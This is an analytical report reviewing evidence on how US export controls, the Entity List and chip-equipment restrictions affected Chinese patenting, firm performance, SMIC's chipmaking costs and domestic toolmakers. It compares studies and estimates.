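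Related patent applications by the 1,321 suppliers in the first group rose by 361%, the largest increase in the study. They rose from about two to about nine a year per hundred suppliers, or by roughly 90 a year across the whole group. The share of suppliers with any related application rose by 4.4 percentage points from about 2%, so the growth was not confined to a few heavy filers.

The data on who supplied whom come from tax invoices that are available only from 2014, a year after the period studied ends, and the links are projected back to the start of the sample. But a company that developed a good substitute after 2007 was more likely to have won an affected firm as a customer by 2014, so some suppliers may be in the affected group because they innovated.

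The comparison is also lopsided because suppliers of jet-engine parts file more patents on jet engines than suppliers of textile machinery do. When patenting rises across the country, the jet-engine suppliers' applications in controlled fields will rise faster, even without an export control. A rise in the suppliers' research spending or total patents would be better evidence of extra innovation, but the study finds no significant increase in either. The suppliers may have moved engineers from other work to the controlled products, which would still help China replace those goods.

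Han and colleagues also report more original innovation among suppliers of Chinese firms under US sanctions, even though the sanctioned firms suffer. Other research finds that sanctions reduce the number and quality of the targeted firms' patents, while Liu and colleagues find the opposite for importers.

### Copying and invention

A rise in applications could mean that Chinese firms were trying to patent copies of foreign technology. To test this, Liu and colleagues counted only the invention patents that China's patent office later granted. Since 2008, Chinese law has treated anything publicly known anywhere in the world as existing technology, so examiners should reject an application that duplicates a foreign patent. Granted patents also rose among affected firms after 2007, and the two groups' trends had not diverged beforehand.

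This makes it unlikely that simple copying of published patents explains the whole increase. Firms could still have reproduced foreign products without patenting them, or patented knowledge that a foreign company had kept secret, since that knowledge was not public. The test also leaves out utility patents, a lesser kind that the main counts include. Patent counts don't distinguish a better machine from the kind of workaround that Hicks expected to be profitable only during a shortage.

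### Cost, quality and time

The study does not measure domestic cost. It also has no data on the prices of Chinese lathes, lasers or navigation instruments, or on the number Chinese factories produced. The tax invoices record the products firms sold to one another and might have shown whether affected firms were buying domestic versions by 2014, but the study uses them only to find suppliers.

Patent counts also do not measure product quality, which was the weak point of the Soviet compressors. A Chinese supplier could patent an improvement to a machine tool years before it could build a tool as accurate and reliable as the American model.

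Without data on cost and quality, the patents are not enough to determine how long the control worked. They suggest that the rule may have made domestic costs fall faster, but they do not establish that it did, or by how much. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the new patents led to lasting technological upgrading or substantial gains in productivity. The rule was aimed at the Chinese armed forces, but the study covers manufacturers in general. Even if every extra patent was a response to the rule, the People's Liberation Army may have waited longer or paid more for the equipment it wanted than it would have under free trade.

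## Chinese firms on the US Entity List

The Entity List restricts sales to particular buyers, whereas the 2007 rule restricted particular goods when a Chinese buyer meant to put them to military use. Once the US Commerce Department lists an organisation, American suppliers need a licence to sell it almost anything that US export rules cover. At least eight studies have examined what happens to listed Chinese firms, and their findings conflict on whether a listing makes a firm invent more or less.

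### How a listing works

The Commerce Department first published the Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The first Chinese entry was the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons. The restrictions still apply when American goods pass through third countries. They also cover a foreign product if controlled American items make up more than 25% of its value, or if its maker used American technology directly, according to *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025). Each entry states how officials will treat licence applications. A few firms get a case-by-case review, but most face a "presumption of denial".

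Before 2018 the United States never added more than 25 Chinese firms to the Entity List in a year. Since then it has added 140 a year on average, with a peak of 308 in 2024, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study from the American research organisation MITRE. The United States added Huawei in 2019 and the chipmaker SMIC in 2020. Totals vary with the counting method, and the paper gives 1,097 Chinese firms in one part and 1,227 in another.

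### Research spending and patents

In the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) find that Chinese firms on the Entity List patent less than similar unlisted firms. They identified 182 listed firms in a worldwide patent database, and their main estimate uses those that were added to the list between 2013 and 2019. Listed firms had been filing an average of 81 patents a year, compared with 14 for other Chinese firms, so they paired each listed firm with an unlisted one in the same sector that had a similar patent record.

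Listed firms' patent applications fell by 9.9% compared with these matched firms, or by 14.0% when patents are weighted by how often later patents cited them. Applications to the American, European and world patent offices fell by about 16%. Another estimator, designed for policies that reach different firms in different years, gives a fall of about 24% in total applications, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

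Zhang and colleagues find a large rise in patent applications by Chinese companies on the Entity List. They compared 30 publicly traded companies on the list with all other publicly traded Chinese firms outside finance, from 2017 to 2022. The 30 companies' patent applications rose by 0.66 on a logarithmic scale, which the paper reports as 66% but which is about 94%. The two groups' trends did not differ measurably in the three years before a company was added to the list. But the 30 companies had already been filing about three times as many patents as the others, and many were in fields such as software and integrated circuits. The study's main equation does not adjust for trends in each industry, so a general boom in Chinese technology patents could look like an effect of the list.

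Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, report that publicly traded manufacturers raised their research spending relative to firm size by 16.6% in the year after a listing. They found little effect, or a negative one, on innovation output. Shen and coauthors, who studied high-tech firms from 2007 to 2020, found a rise in innovation, as did Anwar and coauthors with data from 1997 to 2021. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, point out that such studies often measure research spending as a share of total assets, a ratio that rises if assets shrink.

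Hayakawa and Yang matched firms on the Entity List with unlisted firms of similar productivity, capital per worker, ownership and government subsidy. In the first year of a listing, total assets fell by about 6%, though the fall is not statistically significant under a different estimator. Research spending showed no clear change under either estimator. A 6% fall in assets would, on its own, raise the ratio of research spending to assets by only about 6%, which is less than half of the increase that Hu and colleagues report.

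Huawei shows why a single firm is hard to judge by its research spending. According to Hayakawa and Yang's figures, it spent 101.5 billion yuan on research in 2018, the year before its listing, and 161.5 billion in 2022. But growth slowed to about 12% a year over that period, from 19% a year between 2015 and 2018.

*Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) covers publicly traded manufacturers from 2015 to 2023 and counts a firm as affected if its parent company is on the Entity List. Affected firms applied for more invention patents, but the quality of those patents, measured by the rate of fast-track grants, fell. Quality fell mainly at state-owned firms and in technologies that Chinese industrial policy did not favour.

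| Study | Firms studied | Comparison group | Result for listed firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Patenting firms listed 2013–2019 | Matched on sector and patent record | Patents −9.9%; adjusted for quality, −14.0% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturing and IT firms, 2015–2022 | Matched on productivity, capital, ownership and subsidy | No clear change in research spending |
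| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers, 2013–2022 | Unlisted manufacturers | Research intensity +16.6%; little or negative effect on output |
| Shen and coauthors | High-tech firms, 2007–2020 | Unlisted firms | Innovation up |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 publicly traded companies, 2017–2022 | All other publicly traded firms outside finance | Patents about +94% |
| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | Publicly traded manufacturers, 2015–2023 | Unlisted manufacturers | Applications up, quality down |

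The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the disagreement. Hayakawa and Yang find that the US is more likely to list productive and heavily subsidised firms, which might well have pulled ahead of other firms anyway. The two studies in the table that clearly match listed firms with similar unlisted ones find a fall in patents and no change in research spending, but they cover different firms. A publicly traded company can raise money more easily than most of the firms in a patent database, so it may cope better with being on the Entity List.

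### Lost partners and new suppliers

Cao and colleagues find that the fall in patents came entirely from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Those firms' applications fell by about 19%. Listed firms without American partners filed more than before, mainly because they became more likely to file at least one patent in a given year. After being listed, firms also named fewer American and European inventors on each patent.

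This may help reconcile the World Bank study with the study of the 2007 rule, in which importers of restricted goods patented more. The 2007 rule mainly made some goods harder to buy. A listing covers technology as well as goods, and it may make American engineers and their employers wary of working with the firm. A firm can look for another supplier or try to make a missing part itself, but it may find it harder to replace a colleague who knows what the leading laboratories are doing.

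Some of the fall attributed to the Entity List in the evidence on partners may be due to a wider loss of trust. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Cao and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese scientists who had worked with Americans published less afterwards. Unlisted firms with American partners may have suffered in the same way, but the equation has no separate term for these firms.

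Experience protected firms in the top tenth of their industry by accumulated patents. Their total applications hardly changed after a listing, although their international applications still fell by about 8%. These firms matter more for China's overall capability than their number suggests. The average listed firm filed 81 patents a year and the median firm only six, so a few firms filed most of the patents. The 9.9% estimate is based on percentage changes, which count a small firm about as heavily as Huawei, so the total number of patents from listed firms probably fell by much less.

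The effects also reached unlisted firms in the same technical fields, which filed about 7% fewer patents. Cao and colleagues used patent citations to trace which fields build on which. A field is upstream of a sanctioned field if the sanctioned field's patents cite it, and downstream if its own patents cite the sanctioned field. An upstream field that received 10 percentage points more of its citations from sanctioned fields had about 5% more patent applications. A downstream field that made 10 percentage points more of its citations to sanctioned fields had about 5% fewer. Neither effect is statistically significant for international or high-tech patents. The paper's conclusion reverses the two directions, but its introduction and estimates match the directions given here.

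Chinese suppliers seem to gain customers when a firm is listed. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) find in a preliminary draft, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, that the share prices of a listed firm's Chinese suppliers do better than expected around the announcement, while those of its American suppliers do worse. The Chinese suppliers later became more profitable. They also spent more on research and filed more patents, as did the listed firms and unlisted firms that had imported the same products. The draft does not establish whether the Chinese suppliers' parts are as good or as cheap as the American ones.

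### Revenue, jobs and subsidies

Chinese firms shrink after they are added to the Entity List. Albertson and colleagues had enough financial data from 2012 to 2024 to study 149 listed firms, both private and publicly traded. Averaged over the five years after a listing, revenue was 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, total assets were 36% lower and employment was 33% lower. The revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, although only firms listed before 2020 had been on the list long enough to count toward the fifth-year figure. They found no significant effect on profits or solvency.

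A listing restricts what a firm can buy, but it can also reduce what the firm sells. Albertson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the firm's products get worse without American components, because customers start to see it as a risk, or because it can't make enough to fill its orders. Lower sales slow a firm's progress down its learning curve and leave it less to spend on research.

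These estimates could err in either direction. The study includes only firms with at least three years of data after listing, so it misses any that collapsed quickly. A listed firm may also move sales and patents to a new affiliate with another name, which would make its losses look larger than they are. Albertson and colleagues say they cannot observe such transfers. The average listed firm in their data had about 640 employees, so the results are weak evidence about a company the size of Huawei.

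The Chinese government makes up some of the loss. Hayakawa and Yang find that subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23% in the first year. The increase went mainly to firms facing a presumption of denial, while firms with case-by-case review built up their inventories, probably in case the rules tightened. Subsidies may be one reason listed firms kept up their research spending as their assets fell. Hayakawa and Yang doubt that the government can afford to keep paying them as the list grows.

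### What patents measure

Most of these studies use patents to measure invention because firms file them every year and the records are public. But firms also file patents to get government support. Chinese local governments long paid firms to apply for them, and research cited in *Trading Quality for Quantity?* finds that in the long run these payments increased only the number of applications. The programme has since ended, but a listed firm that wants state support still has a reason to show officials many patents. This could explain why Hu and colleagues find more research without more output, while others find more applications of lower quality.

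A listed firm's international patents may fall more than its inventions do, because foreign patents protect foreign sales and the firm may have fewer of those to protect. But the difference between Chinese and international patents can't explain why the studies disagree about total applications, because the listed firms in Cao and colleagues' data had also filed nearly all of their patents in China.

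Patent citations are a better guide to quality than patent counts, but they also depend on who knows about an invention. If a firm loses its partners abroad, fewer foreign engineers may hear about its work and cite it, even if the work is just as good. Some useful inventions are never patented, because a patent has to describe the invention publicly and a firm that has found a way around an American control may prefer to keep it secret. This is a particular problem in chipmaking, where much of the skill lies in adjusting a production process that outsiders cannot see.

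These studies, like the study of the 2007 rule, do not track the price or performance of the products Chinese firms developed to replace American ones, so they cannot show whether a listing lets China do without those imports sooner.

### A model in which knowledge travels with trade

Comparing listed and unlisted firms cannot reveal a loss that affects both equally, such as Chinese engineers learning less from abroad. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025) address this in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* by modelling 17 large economies and the rest of the world together. In their model, US export controls slow technological progress in both the United States and China. American firms lose Chinese customers and do less research. Chinese firms face less competition from imports, so they do more research in most of the affected industries, but this usually doesn't make up for the knowledge that stops arriving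 from abroad.

In simplified form, the model gives the long-run change in an industry's level of technology, T, as:

T′/T = Σ s_i · (m_i′/m_i)^0.307 · (R_i′/R_i)^0.9

The sum covers all the sources the industry learns from, including its own research. For each source i, s_i is the share of the industry's new knowledge that comes from it, m_i is its share of the industry's purchases, and R_i is the amount of research done there. A prime marks the value after the control. Ma and colleagues estimate the exponent 0.307 from patent citations, which rise by about 0.3% when trade between two countries rises by 1%. They chose 0.9 to fit earlier research on the returns to innovation.

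Suppose a Chinese industry gets 20% of its new knowledge from the United States and 50% from its own research. If the American share of its purchases halves, the American contribution falls by 19%, which reduces the industry's total new knowledge by 3.8%. To recover, the industry would have to increase its own research by about 9%, leaving aside what it learns from replacement suppliers. It would need a larger increase if American firms also did less research, because there would be less to learn from them.

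Ma and colleagues represent the controls as a 30% tax on American exports to China in six industries whose products have both civilian and military uses. In computers and electronics, China's technology parameter, T, falls by 2.2%. Chinese research in that industry also falls, by 1.2%, contrary to the usual pattern. A 100% tax roughly doubles both losses. But in the model, even the 4.6% fall in T under the 100% tax would by itself raise the average cost of Chinese electronics by only about 0.9%. With the 30% tax, real income falls by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States.

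The controls do not harm technology in every industry. Under the 30% tax, China's technology level (T) rises in the industry that includes ships and aircraft, and under the 100% tax, T rises slightly in American electronics. In a revised version of the paper, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) still conclude that the controls reduce technological progress in both countries.

The result depends on knowledge flowing between countries. Ma and colleagues also solve a simplified version of the model with two countries and no knowledge flow between them. In that version, an export control raises the target country's level of technology, because its firms do more research and have no foreign knowledge to lose. The disagreement over whether controls backfire is therefore largely about how much Chinese firms were learning from American ones, and how much of that learning ends when the exports stop.

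Other assumptions limit how well the model applies to a strategic industry. Firms in the model do research only for expected profit, so there is no counterpart to China's state semiconductor funds. The model's tax makes American goods more expensive, whereas a listing with a presumption of denial may stop sales completely. Every country's technology grows at the same rate in the long run, so a control can change how advanced a country is but not its long-run growth rate. The model also leaves out learning through production, so a protected Chinese industry cannot lower its costs by gaining experience.

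Patent citations are an imperfect guide to what engineers learn from trade, because a Chinese engineer can still read an American patent after the imports stop. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, instead use the patents that inventors in one country file in another. Across nearly 40,000 technical fields between 2015 and 2020, they found no significant fall in these filings overall, but a marked fall in a few fields. Those fields tended to rely heavily on basic science, and China was already close behind the United States in them. A model that assumes the same link between trade and learning in every industry may therefore overstate the loss in most fields and understate it in the few where Chinese and American researchers had the most to learn from each other.

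## Chinese chip factories and their machines

Researchers can study cost and quality more closely with chips than with patents, because engineers can cut a chip open and measure it. The controls also vary by machine. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced type of lithography machine, but some can still buy an older type, and most equipment for making less advanced chips remains available.

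### How a factory makes a chip

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, and builds dozens or hundreds of identical chips on it at once. Transistors, the switches that do the calculating, go at the bottom, with a dozen or more layers of wiring above them. For each layer, a deposition machine lays down a thin film and another machine coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine, or scanner, then shines light through a patterned mask onto the photoresist. After a developer washes away part of the photoresist, an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film underneath. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times, then tests the chips and cuts them apart.

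A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Its name, such as "7 nm", once referred to a dimension on the chip but no longer does. A smaller number means that more transistors fit into each square millimetre, and usually that they use less power. TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader, began 7 nm production in 2018 and 5 nm in 2020, and now makes 2 nm chips.

The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern the scanner can print in one exposure:

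finest spacing ≈ wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture)

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners for fine work use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Immersion models, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, reach an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is a line spacing of about 71 nm. In practice, factories need some margin and print lines about 80 nm apart. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light and have an aperture of 0.33, so their limit is about 20 nm.

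Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV scanners. Each has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on some 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. A factory without an EUV scanner can still make patterns finer than 80 nm, but only by building them up in several stages.

### The controls from 2019 to 2026

For years the United States let China buy chipmaking equipment that was some generations old, and raised the limit as the frontier advanced. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, written in late 2024 by Gregory Allen, describes how Washington abandoned this sliding scale. These are the main steps since then:

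- In July 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, cancelled a licence to ship an EUV scanner to SMIC. No EUV scanner has gone to China since.
- In late 2020 Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories. In December the United States put SMIC on the Entity List and barred it from buying equipment that only chips at 10 nm and below require.
- In October 2022 the United States restricted advanced equipment for the whole of China and limited the help that Americans could give its advanced factories. Japan and the Netherlands then tightened their own rules.
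- Since September 2024 the Dutch government has required licences for exports of immersion DUV scanners, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.
- In September 2025 the United States extended its controls to affiliates of listed firms, then suspended the change in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.
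- In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act. It would stop sales of immersion DUV scanners to SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers, and also the servicing of scanners they already have, as Tom's Hardware reports.
- On 19 November 2026 new American rules took effect. Besides restricting rented computing power, they make it harder for contract factories to produce advanced chips for designers that Washington has not approved, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

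The MATCH Act, still a proposal at the end of November, would give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*. But the Dutch government has formally rejected it, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

The dispute matters because China's advanced chips depend on DUV scanners. China imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project. Some Chinese factories may still buy one immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, which is good enough for 7 nm chips.

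### Fine patterns from older scanners

In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a dissection of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that SMIC makes. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, work out from cross-sections how SMIC probably makes the fins, the upright slivers of silicon that form the transistors. The fins stand about 32 nm apart, far closer than a DUV scanner can print in one exposure. SMIC seems to do it like this:

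1. The scanner prints parallel lines 128 nm apart.
2. A deposition machine coats the lines with a thin film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the tops of the lines and from the gaps between them, but leaves it on their sides.
4. Another etch removes the original lines. Two thin walls remain where each line stood, so the spacing is now 64 nm.
5. The factory treats the walls as new lines and repeats steps 2 to 4, which brings the spacing down to 32 nm.
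6. Further exposures, with other masks, remove the pieces that the design does not need.

Steps 1 to 4 are double patterning, and the repeat makes it quadruple patterning. The table compares the spacing on N+3, the SMIC process used for this chip, with the spacing on TSMC's N6. N6 is an older process of the same class, and TSMC could use EUV for it.

| Layer | SMIC N+3 | SMIC's method | TSMC N6 |
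|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | About 32 nm | Quadruple patterning | 34 nm |
| Lowest wires | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning | About 40 nm |
| Second layer of wires | 38 nm | Double patterning | About 57 nm |
| Third layer of wires | 40 nm | Double patterning | About 40 nm |

SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6. SMIC achieves this density partly through tight wiring and partly through compact design, such as putting electrical contacts directly above the working part of a transistor.

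SMIC's N+3 process follows N+1, which was in production by 2022, and N+2, which appeared in Huawei's phones in late 2023. Ahmad and Wagner class N+3 as a 7 nm process, though some press reports call it 5 nm. They estimate that SMIC would need another generation, N+4, to match the density of the 5 nm process that TSMC introduced in 2020.

Little of this began as a Chinese invention. TSMC made its own first 7 nm chips without EUV, and SMIC reportedly copied that process, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, had worked at TSMC and Samsung and brought engineers with him. SMIC has since taken the method further than TSMC needed to, because TSMC could switch to EUV. Quadruple patterning of the lowest wires looks like the kind of advance that Hicks expected to be profitable only during a shortage, because a factory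 with EUV scanners would have much less use for it.

The control on Huawei held back some of its capabilities for longer than others. Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm process when it lost access in late 2020. Three years later it was selling phones with 7 nm chips from SMIC, at a cost it was evidently willing to pay. But its newest phone chip, the Kirin 9030, is still made on a less dense process than the one it lost. On one standard measure, Apple's low-power processor core does 20% more work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. That is more than five times the work per unit of energy, although Huawei's designs account for some of the difference.

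### What a working chip costs

Repeated patterning raises the cost of a wafer, since each extra stage needs more masks, machine time and inspection. It also lowers the yield. Successive patterns have to line up within a few nanometres, and each added stage is another chance to ruin a chip. The two effects multiply:

cost per working chip = cost of wafer / (chips per wafer × yield)

If a wafer costs 1.5 times as much as a competitor's, and 40% of its chips work compared with 90% of the competitor's, each working chip costs 1.5 × 90/40, or about 3.4, times as much.

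SMIC does not publish its yields, so the available figures come from press reports and unnamed sources. In early 2024, the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm products. According to Asia Times, experts consulted by the Financial Times put SMIC's 7 nm yield at less than a third of TSMC's. A year later, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) repeated nearly the same figures for 5 nm. Wccftech later reported a tipster's claim that the 5 nm yield had reached 60 to 70%, but it also quoted another tipster who said the claim was invented.

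| Estimate | Wafer compared with TSMC's | Yield | Working chip compared with TSMC's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1.5 times | 40%, against 90% | 3.4 times |
| 7 nm, early 2024 | 1.4–1.5 times | Under a third of TSMC's | Over 4.2–4.5 times |
| 5 nm, March 2025 | Up to 1.5 times | A third of TSMC's | Up to 4.5 times |
| 5 nm, disputed later claim | 1.5 times (assumed) | 60–70%, against 90% (assumed) | 1.9–2.3 times |

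The last column treats SMIC's prices as its costs. These could differ a lot, because SMIC has state support and its Chinese customers have few other suppliers. The 2025 report may repeat the 2024 one, which leaves one disputed rumour as the only evidence that the cost of SMIC's advanced chips has fallen relative to TSMC's. Xataka On's *China Is Close to Manufacturing 5 nm Chips* puts SMIC's yield at 30% and says a process needs about 70% to be cost-effective.

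Yield also depends on the size of the chip, so two conflicting figures for one process can both be right. If defects land at random, with D of them per square centimetre, a chip of area A has this chance of escaping them all:

yield = e^(−A·D)

The Kirin 9030 covers about 1.4 square centimetres. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 66% of such chips would work. Only 17% of AI chips of 6 square centimetres made on the same line would work, although the maker could save some of the rest by switching off their faulty parts. SMIC's process therefore puts Chinese AI chips at a greater disadvantage than Chinese phone chips.

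Lack of EUV cannot explain all of SMIC's trouble at 7 nm, since TSMC's first 7 nm process didn't use it either. TSMC had more experience, and it could buy the best equipment of every other kind and get help from the makers' engineers. Industry sources told Allen that before October 2022, foreign suppliers trained Chinese chipmakers to use their machines and sometimes did contract research for them on advanced processes. Losing that help may have set SMIC back at 7 nm as much as losing EUV did.

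EUV matters more with every step beyond 7 nm. Ahmad and Wagner expect that N+4 would move at least one more layer of wiring to quadruple patterning. They also expect that it would take longer to develop than N+3 did, cost more and leave less room for error. The cost of each SMIC process may fall as the factory gains experience, but each new process will then start at a higher cost than the last did.

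Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, which has reportedly begun 7 nm production. SMIC would hardly have licensed its best technology to a competitor voluntarily. The licensing will give more factories practice with these processes, though each will have to go through its own period of low yields.

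### Chinese toolmakers

Chinese firms make nearly every kind of chipmaking equipment, mostly for older nodes. Naura sells furnaces, deposition machines and etching machines, and AMEC is best known for etching. Allen calculates that in 2023 Chinese suppliers provided 9.6% by value of the equipment that factories in China bought, and 3.2% of the equipment bought worldwide. The research firm Bernstein put their share of the Chinese market at 15%.

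CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, reports much faster growth since then, with Chinese firms' share of the domestic equipment market rising from 10–15% before the controls tightened to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. In etching and deposition equipment, their share is now 40%. Naura reportedly provides 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines.

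The rise in share may overstate how much domestic toolmakers have grown. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from different sources, which may not count the same things, so a jump from 9.6% or 15% to 25% in one year is doubtful. The share also depends on how much foreign equipment China buys. Chinese factories stockpiled it in 2023 and 2024 because they expected tighter controls, and in July 2024 ASML's chief executive predicted that they would soon buy less. If domestic toolmakers' sales had stayed flat in 2025, a 38% fall in purchases from abroad would still have raised their share from 25% to 35%. Their sales did grow, so the stockpiling explains only part of the rise.

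Shivakumar and colleagues add that the 2025 share beats a Made in China 2025 target of 30%. But the 30% target Allen quotes from the programme's technical roadmap was for equipment at the 20–14 nm level. Most of the recent gains were probably at older nodes, so China may well have missed that target.

The controls also hindered the toolmakers, which have been unable to buy American components or expert advice legally since October 2022. Allen found that research spending at the eight largest publicly traded Chinese equipment firms grew very fast from 2015 onwards, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. He suggests that the earlier controls made Chinese buyers keener on local equipment without cutting off foreign help, as the later ones did. Stockpiling of foreign machines could also explain the slowdown. His data leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which may be spending heavily.

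### Domestic scanners

Lithography has been the weakest part of the Chinese industry. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002 with state backing, has sold almost none of its 90 nm scanners. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker "has ever dared to activate such a machine".

In 2025 Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei, began testing an immersion DUV scanner meant for 28 nm chips, reportedly at SMIC. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that China had started mass production of immersion scanners. Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The Information, a technology news outlet, had earlier reported a plan to make about five scanners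 in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for buyers including SMIC and Hua Hong.

DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported two days later that Aishengna had delivered the first five scanners. The source who spoke to Potkin said the scanner needed more testing and remained far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that high-volume manufacturing depends on yield, speed, alignment and reliability over thousands of wafers, and that a handful of deliveries can't prove any of these. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported that SMEE claims to source more than 90% of the key components in its own scanners within China. A domestic scanner may still need foreign materials, since Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the photoresist for the main kinds of DUV lithography.

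China also has a prototype EUV machine. A team that includes former ASML engineers built it in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, partly from components of older ASML machines. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to Tom's Hardware.

AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to forecast when such machines will enter large-scale commercial use. One method takes the time the foreign industry needed to go from its first efforts to commercial production and adds it to the date China started. The other finds the ASML machine closest to China's current one and adds the years ASML needed from there. For example, Yuliangsheng's scanner resembles what ASML had in 2007. From then, it took 8 years for ASML to have a scanner capable of 7 nm work and 11 years for TSMC to begin commercial 7 nm production.

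| Machine | From the start of China's effort | From China's machine in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, able to make 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, able to make 5 nm chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

If these dates are right, the 2019 control on EUV will last 18 to 25 years. But the dates are based only on ASML's experience, and China doesn't have to repeat ASML's mistakes. For instance, ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin, and China can go straight to tin. China can also hire ASML's former staff, steal its secrets and take apart the DUV scanners it has imported. On the other hand, ASML had world-class suppliers of lenses and lasers before it began work on EUV, and it developed its machines together with the most advanced chipmakers.

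Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS are more optimistic about DUV. The Next Web reports that they expect Chinese immersion scanners to be used in high-volume manufacturing within two to five years, but no viable EUV alternative within a decade. The DUV forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a scanner can be useful for volume production at 28 nm well before it can make 7 nm chips.

### Whether the controls caused the substitution

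China wanted its own chip industry long before 2019. A 2006 national science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In 2014 the government set up a state investment fund for the industry, known as the Big Fund, which invested in AMEC a year later. The Made in China 2025 roadmap, published in September 2015, set targets for chipmaking equipment, including domestic immersion DUV scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030. Public funding for the wider chip effort has come to an estimated $150 billion.

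Allen argues from this record that China would have tried to replace foreign equipment whatever the United States did. He notes that Chinese firms came to dominate solar cells, and the machines that make them, without any American controls on that equipment. He reads Bernstein's analysis of chipmaking as suggesting that China's progress in each segment depended on the difficulty of the technology and on market conditions, rather than on how strictly the United States controlled it. He compares chipmaking equipment to nuclear submarines, arguing that if the United States offered to sell them freely, China would buy them, take them apart, and keep building its own.

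This argument is persuasive about the government's aims, but factories did not buy accordingly. Shivakumar and colleagues describe decades of official pressure on Chinese firms to use domestic chips, with disappointing results because foreign chips were better. Domestic equipment also sold poorly through 2021, despite years of subsidy. A factory that installs an inferior machine risks ruining wafers worth far more than the machine saves, so it has little reason to install one while a better machine is available. Once the supply of foreign machines became uncertain, buying domestic ones also protected factories against being cut off. On this account, the controls brought customers to suppliers that the state had subsidized.

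The memory-chip maker YMTC offers the best evidence for this. In 2019 it began a campaign to remove American technology from its factories, with more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers working on it full time. The company was not yet subject to significant American controls, but the United States had cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American chips in April 2018, and YMTC feared the same would happen to it. Allen, who recounts the episode, accepts that the controls made Chinese firms and officials more eager to replace foreign equipment, but denies that eagerness is enough to make the replacement happen sooner.

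If firms were already acting on fear of future controls in 2019, comparing the years before and after October 2022 will understate the effect of American policy. The comparison will also mix that effect with the effect of orders to buy domestic products, some of which Beijing issued in response to the controls. The rise from 15% to 35% is therefore a poor measure of what the controls did, though they probably had some effect.

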